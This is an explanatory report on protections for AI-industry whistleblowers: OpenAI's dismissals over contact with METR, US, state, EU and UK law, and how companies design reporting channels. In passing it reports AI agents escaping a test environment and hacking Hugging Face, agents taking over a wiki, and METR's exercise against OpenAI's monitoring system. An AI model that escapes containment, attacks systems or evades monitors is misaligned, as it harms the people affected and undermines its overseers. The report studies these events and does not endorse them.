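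OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Both could be true if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information but no settled rule for an investigation that required staff to share it. The researchers write that they do not "believe" they went beyond their jobs and that Korbak "made every effort" to comply, which leaves room for an honest mistake. Balesni's statement that he never shared intellectual property is firmer, and a document could disprove it.

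OpenAI's position on whether the dismissals were related to METR is not entirely clear. Forlini reports that the company did not link them to communication with METR. But NPR paraphrases OpenAI as saying that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

To settle the dispute, it would help to know what information each person shared or opened, which written rule this broke, when that rule took effect, and whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs. The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared memo to the board, which the researchers say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

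Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. The timing is striking because Altman had endorsed employee-like access for evaluators on 12 September. But the argument depends on the dismissed researchers' account of why they were dismissed, and all three writers help AI whistleblowers, either for a living or as advocates.

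The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and on 22 October METR published the results of its exercise against OpenAI's monitoring system. The publication is some evidence that the relationship survived, though much of the work may have been done before the dismissals. Outsiders also can't tell from it whether OpenAI's remaining staff now speak less freely to METR.

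### Why outsiders can rarely prove retaliation

Proving retaliation requires showing that an employee raised a concern, that the people who took action against the employee knew about it, and that it influenced their decision. The first two are often easy to show. The third is harder because it concerns motive, and most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

A dismissed safety researcher's history of speaking out is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Suppose 90 of a company's 100 safety researchers raised a concern in the past year, because looking for problems is their job. If the company picked three of the 100 at random and dismissed them, there would be a 73% chance that all three had raised a concern. Timing can mislead in the same way, because someone who objects to something every month will have objected within weeks of being dismissed, whatever the reason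 for the dismissal.

A dismissal can be retaliatory even if the employee did break a rule. If a policy on sensitive information is broad enough, most employees will break it at some point, so a company that wants to get rid of a critic can probably find a violation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has said that the company's main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers months earlier. He has also said that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him rather than warning him because of a memo he had written about its security. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his departure. If his account is right, the violation and the criticism both contributed, and an outsider who knew only about the document would have thought he was dismissed just for sharing it.

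Companies have good reasons to say little publicly about a dismissal. Details could expose the confidential information involved, invade a colleague's privacy or lead to a defamation suit, so a vague public statement is not good evidence of a pretext. These reasons don't explain why a company would refuse to give the dismissed person a written explanation, as Korbak says happened to him. An outside researcher can ask the person to sign a statement permitting the company to discuss the case. If the company still won't name the rule allegedly broken and the date, its refusal is somewhat stronger evidence of a pretext, though it may simply be following its lawyers' advice.

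### What to settle in writing

Outside researchers cannot stop a company from dismissing someone, but they can make it harder for the company to reclassify approved contact as a breach. Before an authorised source shares anything, the researcher and the company should agree on the following:

1. Who is authorising the contact, by name and position. This should be someone with authority over confidential information, such as the head of legal or security. Balesni understood that senior people supported his work, but an understanding is difficult to prove afterwards.
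2. Which subjects, documents and models the source may discuss, and which they may not. For embedded evaluators it is better to permit everything except a short list, because they lose most of the benefit if staff need approval for each conversation.
3. Which channels the source may use, including whether informal calls and messages count as authorised.
4. Who removes sensitive details from documents, and who confirms that the result is safe to send.
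5. Which version of the company's policy applies. Any change should take effect only after written notice, and should not apply to earlier contact.
6. What happens after a mistake. The researcher might delete the material and tell the company, which in turn agrees not to punish an error that the source made in good faith and reported promptly.
7. Whether the researcher may publicly confirm that the contact was authorised if the company later disputes it.

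The researcher should keep a copy of the agreement and a dated log of what the source shared. The source should also have a copy that the company allows them to keep outside its systems. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Someone who leaves that way may lose access to the emails that would prove they had permission.

These steps suit only people whose employer has approved the conversation. If a source is talking without permission, the company could use a signed agreement and a dated log to identify and dismiss them.

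## Working out what the law protects

Whether a company may punish an insider who talks without permission depends on who the person is, what they report, whom they tell, what they believe, and what a court can do about retaliation. A report normally has to meet the law's conditions on every point, so an engineer can describe a real danger accurately and still be unprotected if she told the wrong person.

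Suppose an engineer maintains the sealed environment where her company tests models' hacking ability, and she has good reason to think it won't contain the next model. Her manager has heard her concerns but wants to go ahead, and the company isn't breaking any law. She tells a government office, then a journalist, then an outside evaluator. Sayidali and colleagues discuss a similar case, based on the Hugging Face break-in, and find it unclear whether current US law would protect even the report to the government.

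### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as aviation, nuclear power, railways and food, but not for AI. Staff at AI companies mostly have to rely on laws about misleading investors.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report suspected securities fraud and some other kinds of fraud to a supervisor or the government. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that it may cover staff of publicly traded companies with AI products. Employees of Google and Meta could use it, as could Anthropic's if the company completes the share sale it has filed for. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies, but since a 2018 Supreme Court decision it has protected only people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission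 (SEC), the financial markets regulator. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from obstructing such reports, for example by enforcing a non-disclosure agreement.

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI employees tried this route in July 2024. They complained that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also argued that a company misleads its investors if it breaks its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument has a weakness, because a company that never made any commitments could build a dangerous model without misleading anyone. The engineer would need evidence that her employer had told investors something untrue about its test environments.

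State courts offer a little more protection. In 44 states an employee can sue over a dismissal that violates "public policy", but Wilson and colleagues write that courts have required the employee to identify a specific law that the employer broke.

Trade secrets are a separate problem. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Even if a state law stopped the company from firing the engineer for reporting a danger, the company might still be able to sue her under federal law over the documents she attached. She would be safer describing the weakness and its likely consequences without including any code.

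### California's two laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the law that matters most to staff of frontier developers. It protects every employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or inside the company. It does not protect contractors, or employees who report dangers that break no law.

SB 53 partly filled the second gap on 1 January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over her or the power to investigate. In the text reproduced by FindLaw, a legal reference site, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic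 risk".

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to FindLaw. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says a court could read this broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of the safety team. The engineer has a good claim because containing models is her job. A colleague from another team who read the same logs might not be covered. The law also requires companies to notify covered employees of their rights, so a notice addressed to her would be useful evidence that the company considers her covered.

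The danger is harder to establish. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
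- evade the control of its developer or user.

The escape the engineer fears is on the list, but she would also have to explain how it could cause harm on that scale. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will discourage people from reporting. The statute does not specify how likely the harm has to be.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's July incident. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Because the law did not cover the incident, its danger clause might not have protected an engineer who had predicted exactly what happened to Hugging Face, even though it might have protected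 one who predicted something much worse. An engineer giving such a warning should describe both the most likely outcome and the worst one she can realistically defend.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for whistleblower protection. An earlier version covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Other changes helped insiders by lowering the harm threshold, originally 100 deaths or serious injuries, and by explicitly banning contracts that silence staff. The original ban on silencing staff did not mention contracts, so it might have allowed individual non-disclosure agreements.

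**Checking the company's own promises.** The engineer should also compare the test with her company's published safety framework before concluding that the company is obeying the law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It also bars them from making materially false statements about how they manage that risk. If the framework promises to run dangerous models only in a secure environment, going ahead with the test could break the law. She could then report a suspected violation under section 1102.5 without having to show a risk of 50 deaths. She would need only reasonable cause to believe that the company was violating the law, so she would still be protected if she made an honest and reasonable mistake.

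This route depends on how specific the framework's promises are, because a vague promise is hard to break. It also depends on the company's size and how much computing power it used to train its models. LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer in January 2026, though other companies have probably qualified since then with newer models.

The same law makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show only that, on the balance of probabilities, her report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. This helps employees most when the company had both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one. A court can also order the company to suspend the punishment while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the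 punishment would frighten other staff.

The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a large AI company, so the main deterrent is the threat of a lawsuit.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. A covered employee may use it to send a report in "good faith", but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified her and retaliated. LawAI notes that nothing explicitly forbids the company from trying to identify her.

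### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's Labor Law gives the engineer better protection than California's AI law. Section 740 covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if no law has been broken, and it extends to former employees and many independent contractors. She generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, and she has done so. The law makes exceptions to this requirement, including for an imminent and serious danger. A court can order reinstatement and back pay, as well as punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful.

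New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally had a whistleblower section, which also covered contractors. The state removed it in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 740 still applies, which limits the effect of the removal, but AI staff lose a law that would have explicitly covered their employers and concerns.

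Illinois has a similar general law protecting any employee who believes in good faith that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger. It also protects some reports to supervisors at organisations that contract with the employer, which might include outside evaluators.

Illinois's separate AI law, SB 315 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It copies most of California's whistleblower wording, including the catastrophic threshold, and adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient of reports. But it omits California's rules on the burden of proof and court orders, lists no fine for retaliation, and gives employees no new right to sue. An engineer in Illinois would probably do better under the older law, which the new one leaves intact.

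The text also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts any employee report "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. Until the legislature corrects this, a source in Illinois should ask a lawyer whether someone could obtain her report through such a request.

Connecticut's law for frontier developers took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It protects whistleblowers as defined in existing state law, as well as employees who work on catastrophic risks and reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The threshold for catastrophic risk is again 50 people or $1 billion (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), but the definition leaves out models that evade their developer's control (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The engineer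 would have to fit her concern into another category, for example by explaining what the escaped model might attack. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* puts the maximum penalty at $1,000 per violation.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Each member state implements the directive through its own law. The directive protects a wider group than any of the US laws, including contractors, their staff, job applicants, shareholders, board members and volunteers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. Protecting relatives matters in AI because couples often both work in the industry.

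The report has to concern a breach of EU law, which the directive defines broadly to include breaches that are very likely to happen and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a test environment that cannot contain a model might well qualify as a breach. The main difficulty is that the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so an internal prototype like the one behind most of the July attack could fall outside it.

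The engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She may go straight to the authorities. She may also go to the press if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She need not wait if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would probably not deal with the problem.

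The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 covers dangers directly. It protects a worker's report if she reasonably believes that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered" and that the report is in the public interest. The act sets no minimum number of deaths. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an employment appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in the same part of the act to mean more probable than not. An engineer who sees a one-in-five chance of harm might therefore have trouble qualifying for protection, although she could argue that such a chance is itself a danger.

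She can tell her employer, or an official body on the government's list of "prescribed persons" for the subject concerned. The list changes from time to time, so she should check it before writing to an office such as the AI Security Institute. Telling a journalist is riskier. She must believe her information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must behave reasonably. She must usually also have raised the matter already, or reasonably fear retaliation or a cover-up. The conditions are looser for an exceptionally serious problem. A contract cannot take these rights away, and compensation for a dismissal has no upper limit.

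### What counts as a "substantial and specific danger"

This phrase appears in the New York and Illinois laws and has been in the federal law protecting US government employees for decades. Court decisions on the federal law are the best guide to what it means.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court decided what counts as a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It excluded harm that could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had told the Washington Post that accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The court ruled in 2010 that this was a protected disclosure. Extra road accidents are far less serious than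 50 deaths in one incident, so the phrase by itself does not require a catastrophe. SB 53 uses almost the same words but adds a condition about catastrophic risk, which sets a much higher bar.

The engineer has a strong case under the court's criteria. OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a similar environment, her company's test is about to start, and an escaped hacking agent could do serious damage. A researcher who believes that AI might destroy humanity within 20 years has a weaker case because the harm, though far greater, is distant and hard to tie to a particular decision. Bullock and Arnold expect that the leading federal bill, which uses the same phrase, would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. Many of the insiders who have spoken publicly about AI worry about such long-term risks, and even a good law protecting reports of danger would do little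 for them unless they could point to something more immediate.

### The proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in the US Congress in 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at AI companies who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone with authority inside the company.

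They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond to" a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues say this last clause protects anyone who discloses such a danger. Read strictly, it applies only if the company has responded badly. The engineer would probably qualify because her manager has already dismissed her warning, but someone who went to a regulator on the day she noticed the problem might not. Congress could avoid the question by protecting reports of the danger itself.

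An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If it had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. This deadline addresses the problem of slow investigations. Wilson and colleagues cite John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower whose complaint led to a government investigation that took nearly four years. The bill gives people up to six years to sue, but it borrows its procedure for Labor Department complaints from aviation law, which allows only 90 days to file one. An employee who relied on the longer period could miss the 90-day deadline.

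A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay, with interest. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for a year would receive $800,000 before interest. The bill does not mention unvested equity, which may be worth more than her salary. A court would have to decide whether it counted as pay or came under the bill's provision for "any other appropriate remedy". Employers could not use contracts to remove these rights or to force staff into arbitration first.

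Its supporters still want changes:

- AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, points out that protection stops at former employees and contractors. Staff of outside evaluators would often fall outside it, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. Anthropic does not pay the METR employees who work in its offices, so it would not count as their employer.
- Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues that the bill should protect people who report that a company has broken its own safety rules. California already does this for the published frameworks of large developers. A federal version would also need to stop companies from responding by promising less.
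- Bullock and Arnold note that the bill would probably not protect disclosures to watchdog groups, and Wilson and colleagues would keep the ban on publicly disclosing trade secrets.

The Senate sent the bill to a committee in May 2025, and BillTrack50, a legislative database, still listed that as the bill's last action a year later. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the best chance of getting a vote. The amendment was still pending in August. Submitting an amendment does not make it part of the bill, so these protections can't be relied on unless they appear in the defence act that the president signs. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse.

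Sayidali and colleagues also find useful whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, though they have more reservations about it. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026, could help insiders indirectly. Each would give developers new legal duties, and California already protects employees who report violations of federal law. New federal safety duties would therefore extend that protection to reports of some dangers that currently break no law.

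### Trade secrets and unfounded reports

The most serious objection to broader protection is that it could expose trade secrets. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's methods by hiring one of its engineers. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help people who want to copy it.

Confidential reports to the government avoid most of this risk. Wilson and colleagues add that an employee can often report a test result without explaining the method behind it, and that they know of few cases in which whistleblowers revealed trade secrets. That record comes mainly from other industries, and an AI company's secrets may be unusually valuable to foreign governments. This is a good reason to require the office that receives the report to handle it securely, but not to deny the engineer protection when she contacts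 that office. The objection is much stronger against protecting disclosures to the press.

Companies may also worry about unfounded reports, since an employee who expects to lose her job could report an exaggerated danger so that any dismissal looks like retaliation. Requiring a reasonable belief excludes reports with no basis, and the laws still let companies dismiss people for unrelated misconduct. But a company that has to prove its reasons by clear and convincing evidence may keep a poorly performing employee to avoid a lawsuit. That drawback seems worth accepting, because employees with genuine concerns would rarely win if retaliation were harder to prove, and a mistaken report to a regulator usually takes the company time to explain rather than damaging its reputation.

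Legal uncertainty already keeps people quiet. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee said they knew of no government reporting channel and thought using one would have breached their confidentiality agreements.

### The engineer's three disclosures

The table assumes the engineer works where each law applies. "No" means the law does not protect this disclosure, though she might have a claim on other grounds.

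| Law | Position in December 2026 | Government office | Journalist | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank (US) | In force | Only if she reasonably believes the company misled investors | No | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | In force | Only if she reasonably suspects a violation, such as a breach of the published framework | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Yes, if she is a covered employee, the risk is catastrophic, and she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
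| New York, section 740 | In force | Yes, since she told her employer first | No | No |
| Illinois, general law | In force | Yes | Probably not | Possibly, if the evaluator has a contract with her employer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | As under SB 53, and she may also tell the emergency management agency | No | No |
| Connecticut, frontier AI law | In force | Doubtful, because the definition leaves out loss of control | Doubtful | Doubtful |
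| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force for the AI Act | Yes, if the weakness is a breach of the AI Act or likely to become one | Only if it is also urgent, or the authorities have failed to act or probably would | Only if the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel |
| UK Employment Rights Act | In force | Yes, if the office is on the list for this subject | Only under the stricter conditions | Yes, if company procedure allows it; otherwise under the stricter conditions |
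| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Not law | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly | No | No |

The order in which a whistleblower makes her disclosures can affect her legal protection. In the EU and the UK, going to the authorities first can help her qualify for protection when she later speaks to a journalist. In the United States, speaking to the journalist later can weaken the protection she already has, because a company that dismisses her can argue that it would have done so for that conversation alone. A researcher who interviews someone in this position should ask whether she has made or plans to make a protected disclosure, and suggest that she see a lawyer before the interview.

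Her disclosure to the evaluator would probably do the most good, since an evaluator could understand the weakness and might be able to test it. Yet most of the US laws don't cover it. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. A researcher dismissed for that reason would usually need some other basis for a claim. British and EU law let a company solve this itself by making an evaluator part of its official reporting procedure. An American company can promise in writing not to punish staff who talk to its evaluators, but its employees would then be relying on a contract, without the special rules on proof of whistleblower laws.

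## Choosing and designing a channel for reports

The engineer who doubts her company's test environment has to decide whom to tell, and legal protection is only one consideration. Her manager could stop the test this afternoon but would know exactly who had objected. A regulator might keep her name secret for years and never open the file. These are the eight recipients she is most likely to consider:

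| Recipient | What they can do | How well they protect her identity | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Stop or change the test at once | Not at all | The manager made the decision she objects to |
| Company hotline | Record the concern and pass it to someone senior | Fairly well, unless the details point to her | Staff close the case without examining the danger |
| Board | Overrule management | Poorly, since directors may ask executives about the report | Directors depend on management for the facts |
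| Regulator | Demand documents and impose fines | Well, unless its questions to the company give her away | No law covers the danger, or the report waits in a queue |
| Her own lawyer | Explain her rights and report on her behalf | Very well | The lawyer cannot fix the danger, and may be expensive |
| Support organisation | Find her a lawyer, an expert or money | Usually well, but often without a lawyer's legal privilege | It has no power over the company |
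| Outside researcher | Judge whether the danger is real | It depends on the researcher's habits and contracts | The company treats the contact as a leak |
| Journalist | Make the danger public | Often well, but a leaked document can expose her | She loses control of the story |

### Starting inside the company

Most whistleblowers report to their employer first. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 75% of people whose reports succeeded at the SEC had already raised the matter internally. AI staff have an extra reason to start there, because research teams argue about safety every day and a colleague who knows the system can often tell quickly whether a worry is justified.

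But 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. This is only partly because most whistleblowers do so. Suppose 75 of 100 whistleblowers report internally first, and 20 of the 100 suffer retaliation. If 95% of those 20 had reported internally, retaliation would affect 19 of the 75 (25%) but only one of the other 25 (4%), so reporting internally first would carry about six times the risk. This estimate is very rough because the 75% and 95% figures describe different groups, but the direction is plausible because an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

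The National Whistleblower Center, a US non-profit, advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that company lawyers have to act in the company's interest and need not pass a complaint on to the government. An anonymous hotline would add little protection for the engineer, because her manager has already heard her argument and would recognise it.

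### What the companies have published

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, replaced that three-page version with a 13-page one. Staff and contractors can go to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Compliance team, or use an anonymous "Integrity Line" that lets OpenAI ask follow-up questions without learning who made the report. They may also report to an outside authority without telling the company.

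OpenAI's next steps depend on whether it classifies the report as "Misconduct" or an "AI Safety Concern". Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's AI safety policies. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people, and OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An AI Safety Concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could cause harm. Compliance checks with experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it may refer the matter to senior leadership or the board's safety committee. OpenAI writes that this review is not "a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for completing it.

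If the engineer worked at OpenAI and reported only that the test environment was unsafe, Compliance could find that her manager knew about the weakness and had the authority to proceed, then close the case with the weakness still there. She would have a better claim to an investigation if she could show that the company was knowingly breaking its published safety framework, which might also violate SB 53.

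AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, though OpenAI says it was already revising the policy when it received them. But AIWI found no right of appeal and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. It also noted that OpenAI's promise to get people's consent before sharing their identity appears only in the appendix on the EU. More generally, a promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court when the company employs its staff at will.

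Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. AIWI reports that anonymous complaints go through an outside platform to the executive in charge of that framework, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Complaints about that executive go to the company's president, who is the chief executive's sister. But Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring how its channel works. Research partners and outside evaluators also seem to be able to use the channel, although AIWI was not sure of the policy's exact scope.

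A channel for reporting breaches of a company's own commitments covers less when the company weakens or drops them, because staff can't report a breach of a commitment that no longer exists. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

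The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies disclosed in late 2025, shortly before Anthropic published its policy. The overall grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Public information about whistleblowing | Overall safety grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three reporting channels listed; policy promised | C+ |
| OpenAI | Full policy | C+ |
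| Google DeepMind | No policy; Google's code of conduct lists channels and bans retaliation | C |
| xAI | No policy; a statement that staff may report imminent threats to public safety to the government | D |
| Z.ai | None found; the company skipped the survey questions on this subject | D |
| Meta | No policy; its code of conduct mentions one that outsiders cannot retrieve | D |
| DeepSeek | None found | D |
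| Alibaba Cloud | No policy; its code of ethics mentions whistleblower rules and tells staff to contact a compliance officer | D- |

These grades cover all of a company's safety practices, so they are a poor guide to its hotline. By July 2026 OpenAI's grade had fallen to C, even though its whistleblowing policy had improved. A company that publishes nothing may still have a good system, and both Google DeepMind and xAI gave the Future of Life Institute more details in its survey. But job applicants can't compare unpublished policies. In the institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), xAI explained that it keeps its policy private because it "Only applies to xAI employees". Most staff policies apply only to employees, and companies can still publish them.

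AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, which launched a campaign in July 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's channels. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI doesn't give the number of interviews, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, publishing the policies would help anyone who is afraid to ask, because they could read them at home.

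AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what happens to them and how many people complain of retaliation. AIWI's founder told Transformer that one company, which he would not name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

### Why executives are wary

Executives fear that broad whistleblowing rights would make their companies unmanageable or let staff release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Transformer considers both fears legitimate. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

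The worry about management has some merit. A frontier developer makes many disputed decisions about tests and launches, and if everyone who was overruled could demand a full investigation, managers would spend much of their time defending old decisions. OpenAI's separate review for safety concerns is a reasonable way to prevent this, but it would be more credible if an expert who had no part in the original decision had to judge whether the danger was real.

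Reporting to a hotline or the board poses little risk to trade secrets, since the information never leaves the company. Under OpenAI's policy, employees should report misconduct by colleagues, including leaking to the media and taking documents out of the company's systems without legal protection.

### Regulators and official reporting tools

A regulator can demand records that the company would not volunteer. In November 2025, according to Transformer, the EU launched a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, runs the tool. It accepts anonymous reports of suspected breaches and lets the office send questions back. California's attorney general runs a hotline that OpenAI's policy recommends for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems.

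Reporting channels usually fail by leaving reports unanswered. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to Beri and Baker. They cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sift these tips, so each would have to handle roughly two to three every working day. AIWI notes that nobody has said publicly whether the SEC acted on OpenAI employees' complaint of July 2024. Investigations are often confidential, so the employees may be unable to tell whether the SEC is investigating their complaint or has ignored it.

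Regulators can also make companies take internal complaints more seriously. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that a whistleblower programme at the US Justice Department makes interfering with a report more likely to bring criminal consequences. The department also tells prosecutors to ask what controls a company has on its use of AI.

### Lawyers, support groups, researchers and journalists

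AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising any high-stakes concern, even inside the company. The lawyer can work out which laws apply and show the client how to keep evidence legally. A lawyer can also submit a report for an anonymous client. The SEC allows this, and the client can still claim a reward.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs three services for people who aren't ready to report. Its Contact Hub puts them in touch with specialist non-profits and free legal help, and its Defense Grants offer financial support. Through Third Opinion, an insider can help choose independent experts and question them anonymously without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether an environment with certain general features would contain a model with certain abilities. This would work less well if the weakness lay in details she couldn't disclose. Other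 groups include Psst, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, and the Government Accountability Project, which works with US whistleblowers in many fields.

Outside researchers can judge a technical claim better than most lawyers or officials. But a company may object even to contact that an employee believed it had approved, as OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 showed. Researchers can sometimes work from public evidence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how a team led by the Nightingale Collective found posts by OpenAI's agents on a German website and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. An insider who pointed researchers to a site like this would probably still breach a confidentiality agreement, but the company would have no leaked document to trace.

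The team published its findings on a Friday, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. Publicity can produce a fast response, and is the main thing a journalist can offer. A journalist can also show that many people share a concern without exposing any of them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. In the experience of Transformer's writer, whistleblowers usually go to the press as a last resort, after raising the problem informally and then trying an official channel.

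### What thirty past cases can support

Anyone designing a new channel would like to know what makes people use one. For Beri and Baker's study of whistleblowers, Beri drew 30 cases at random from Wikipedia's and the Government Accountability Project's lists of notable whistleblowers. He typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the report and the motives. The study gives a range where information was missing. For example, 17 whistleblowers suffered retaliation and three cases were unclear, so the rate was 57% to 67%.

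At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive, ten had a grudge and eight had a financial motive. Because whistleblowers have an obvious reason to claim noble motives, Beri compared several accounts of each case. The most common deterrents were the social cost (at least 14 cases), fear of retaliation (13) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (12). A ban on dismissal addresses only the fear of retaliation. Telling people how the channel handled earlier reports would reduce their doubt that anyone will act.

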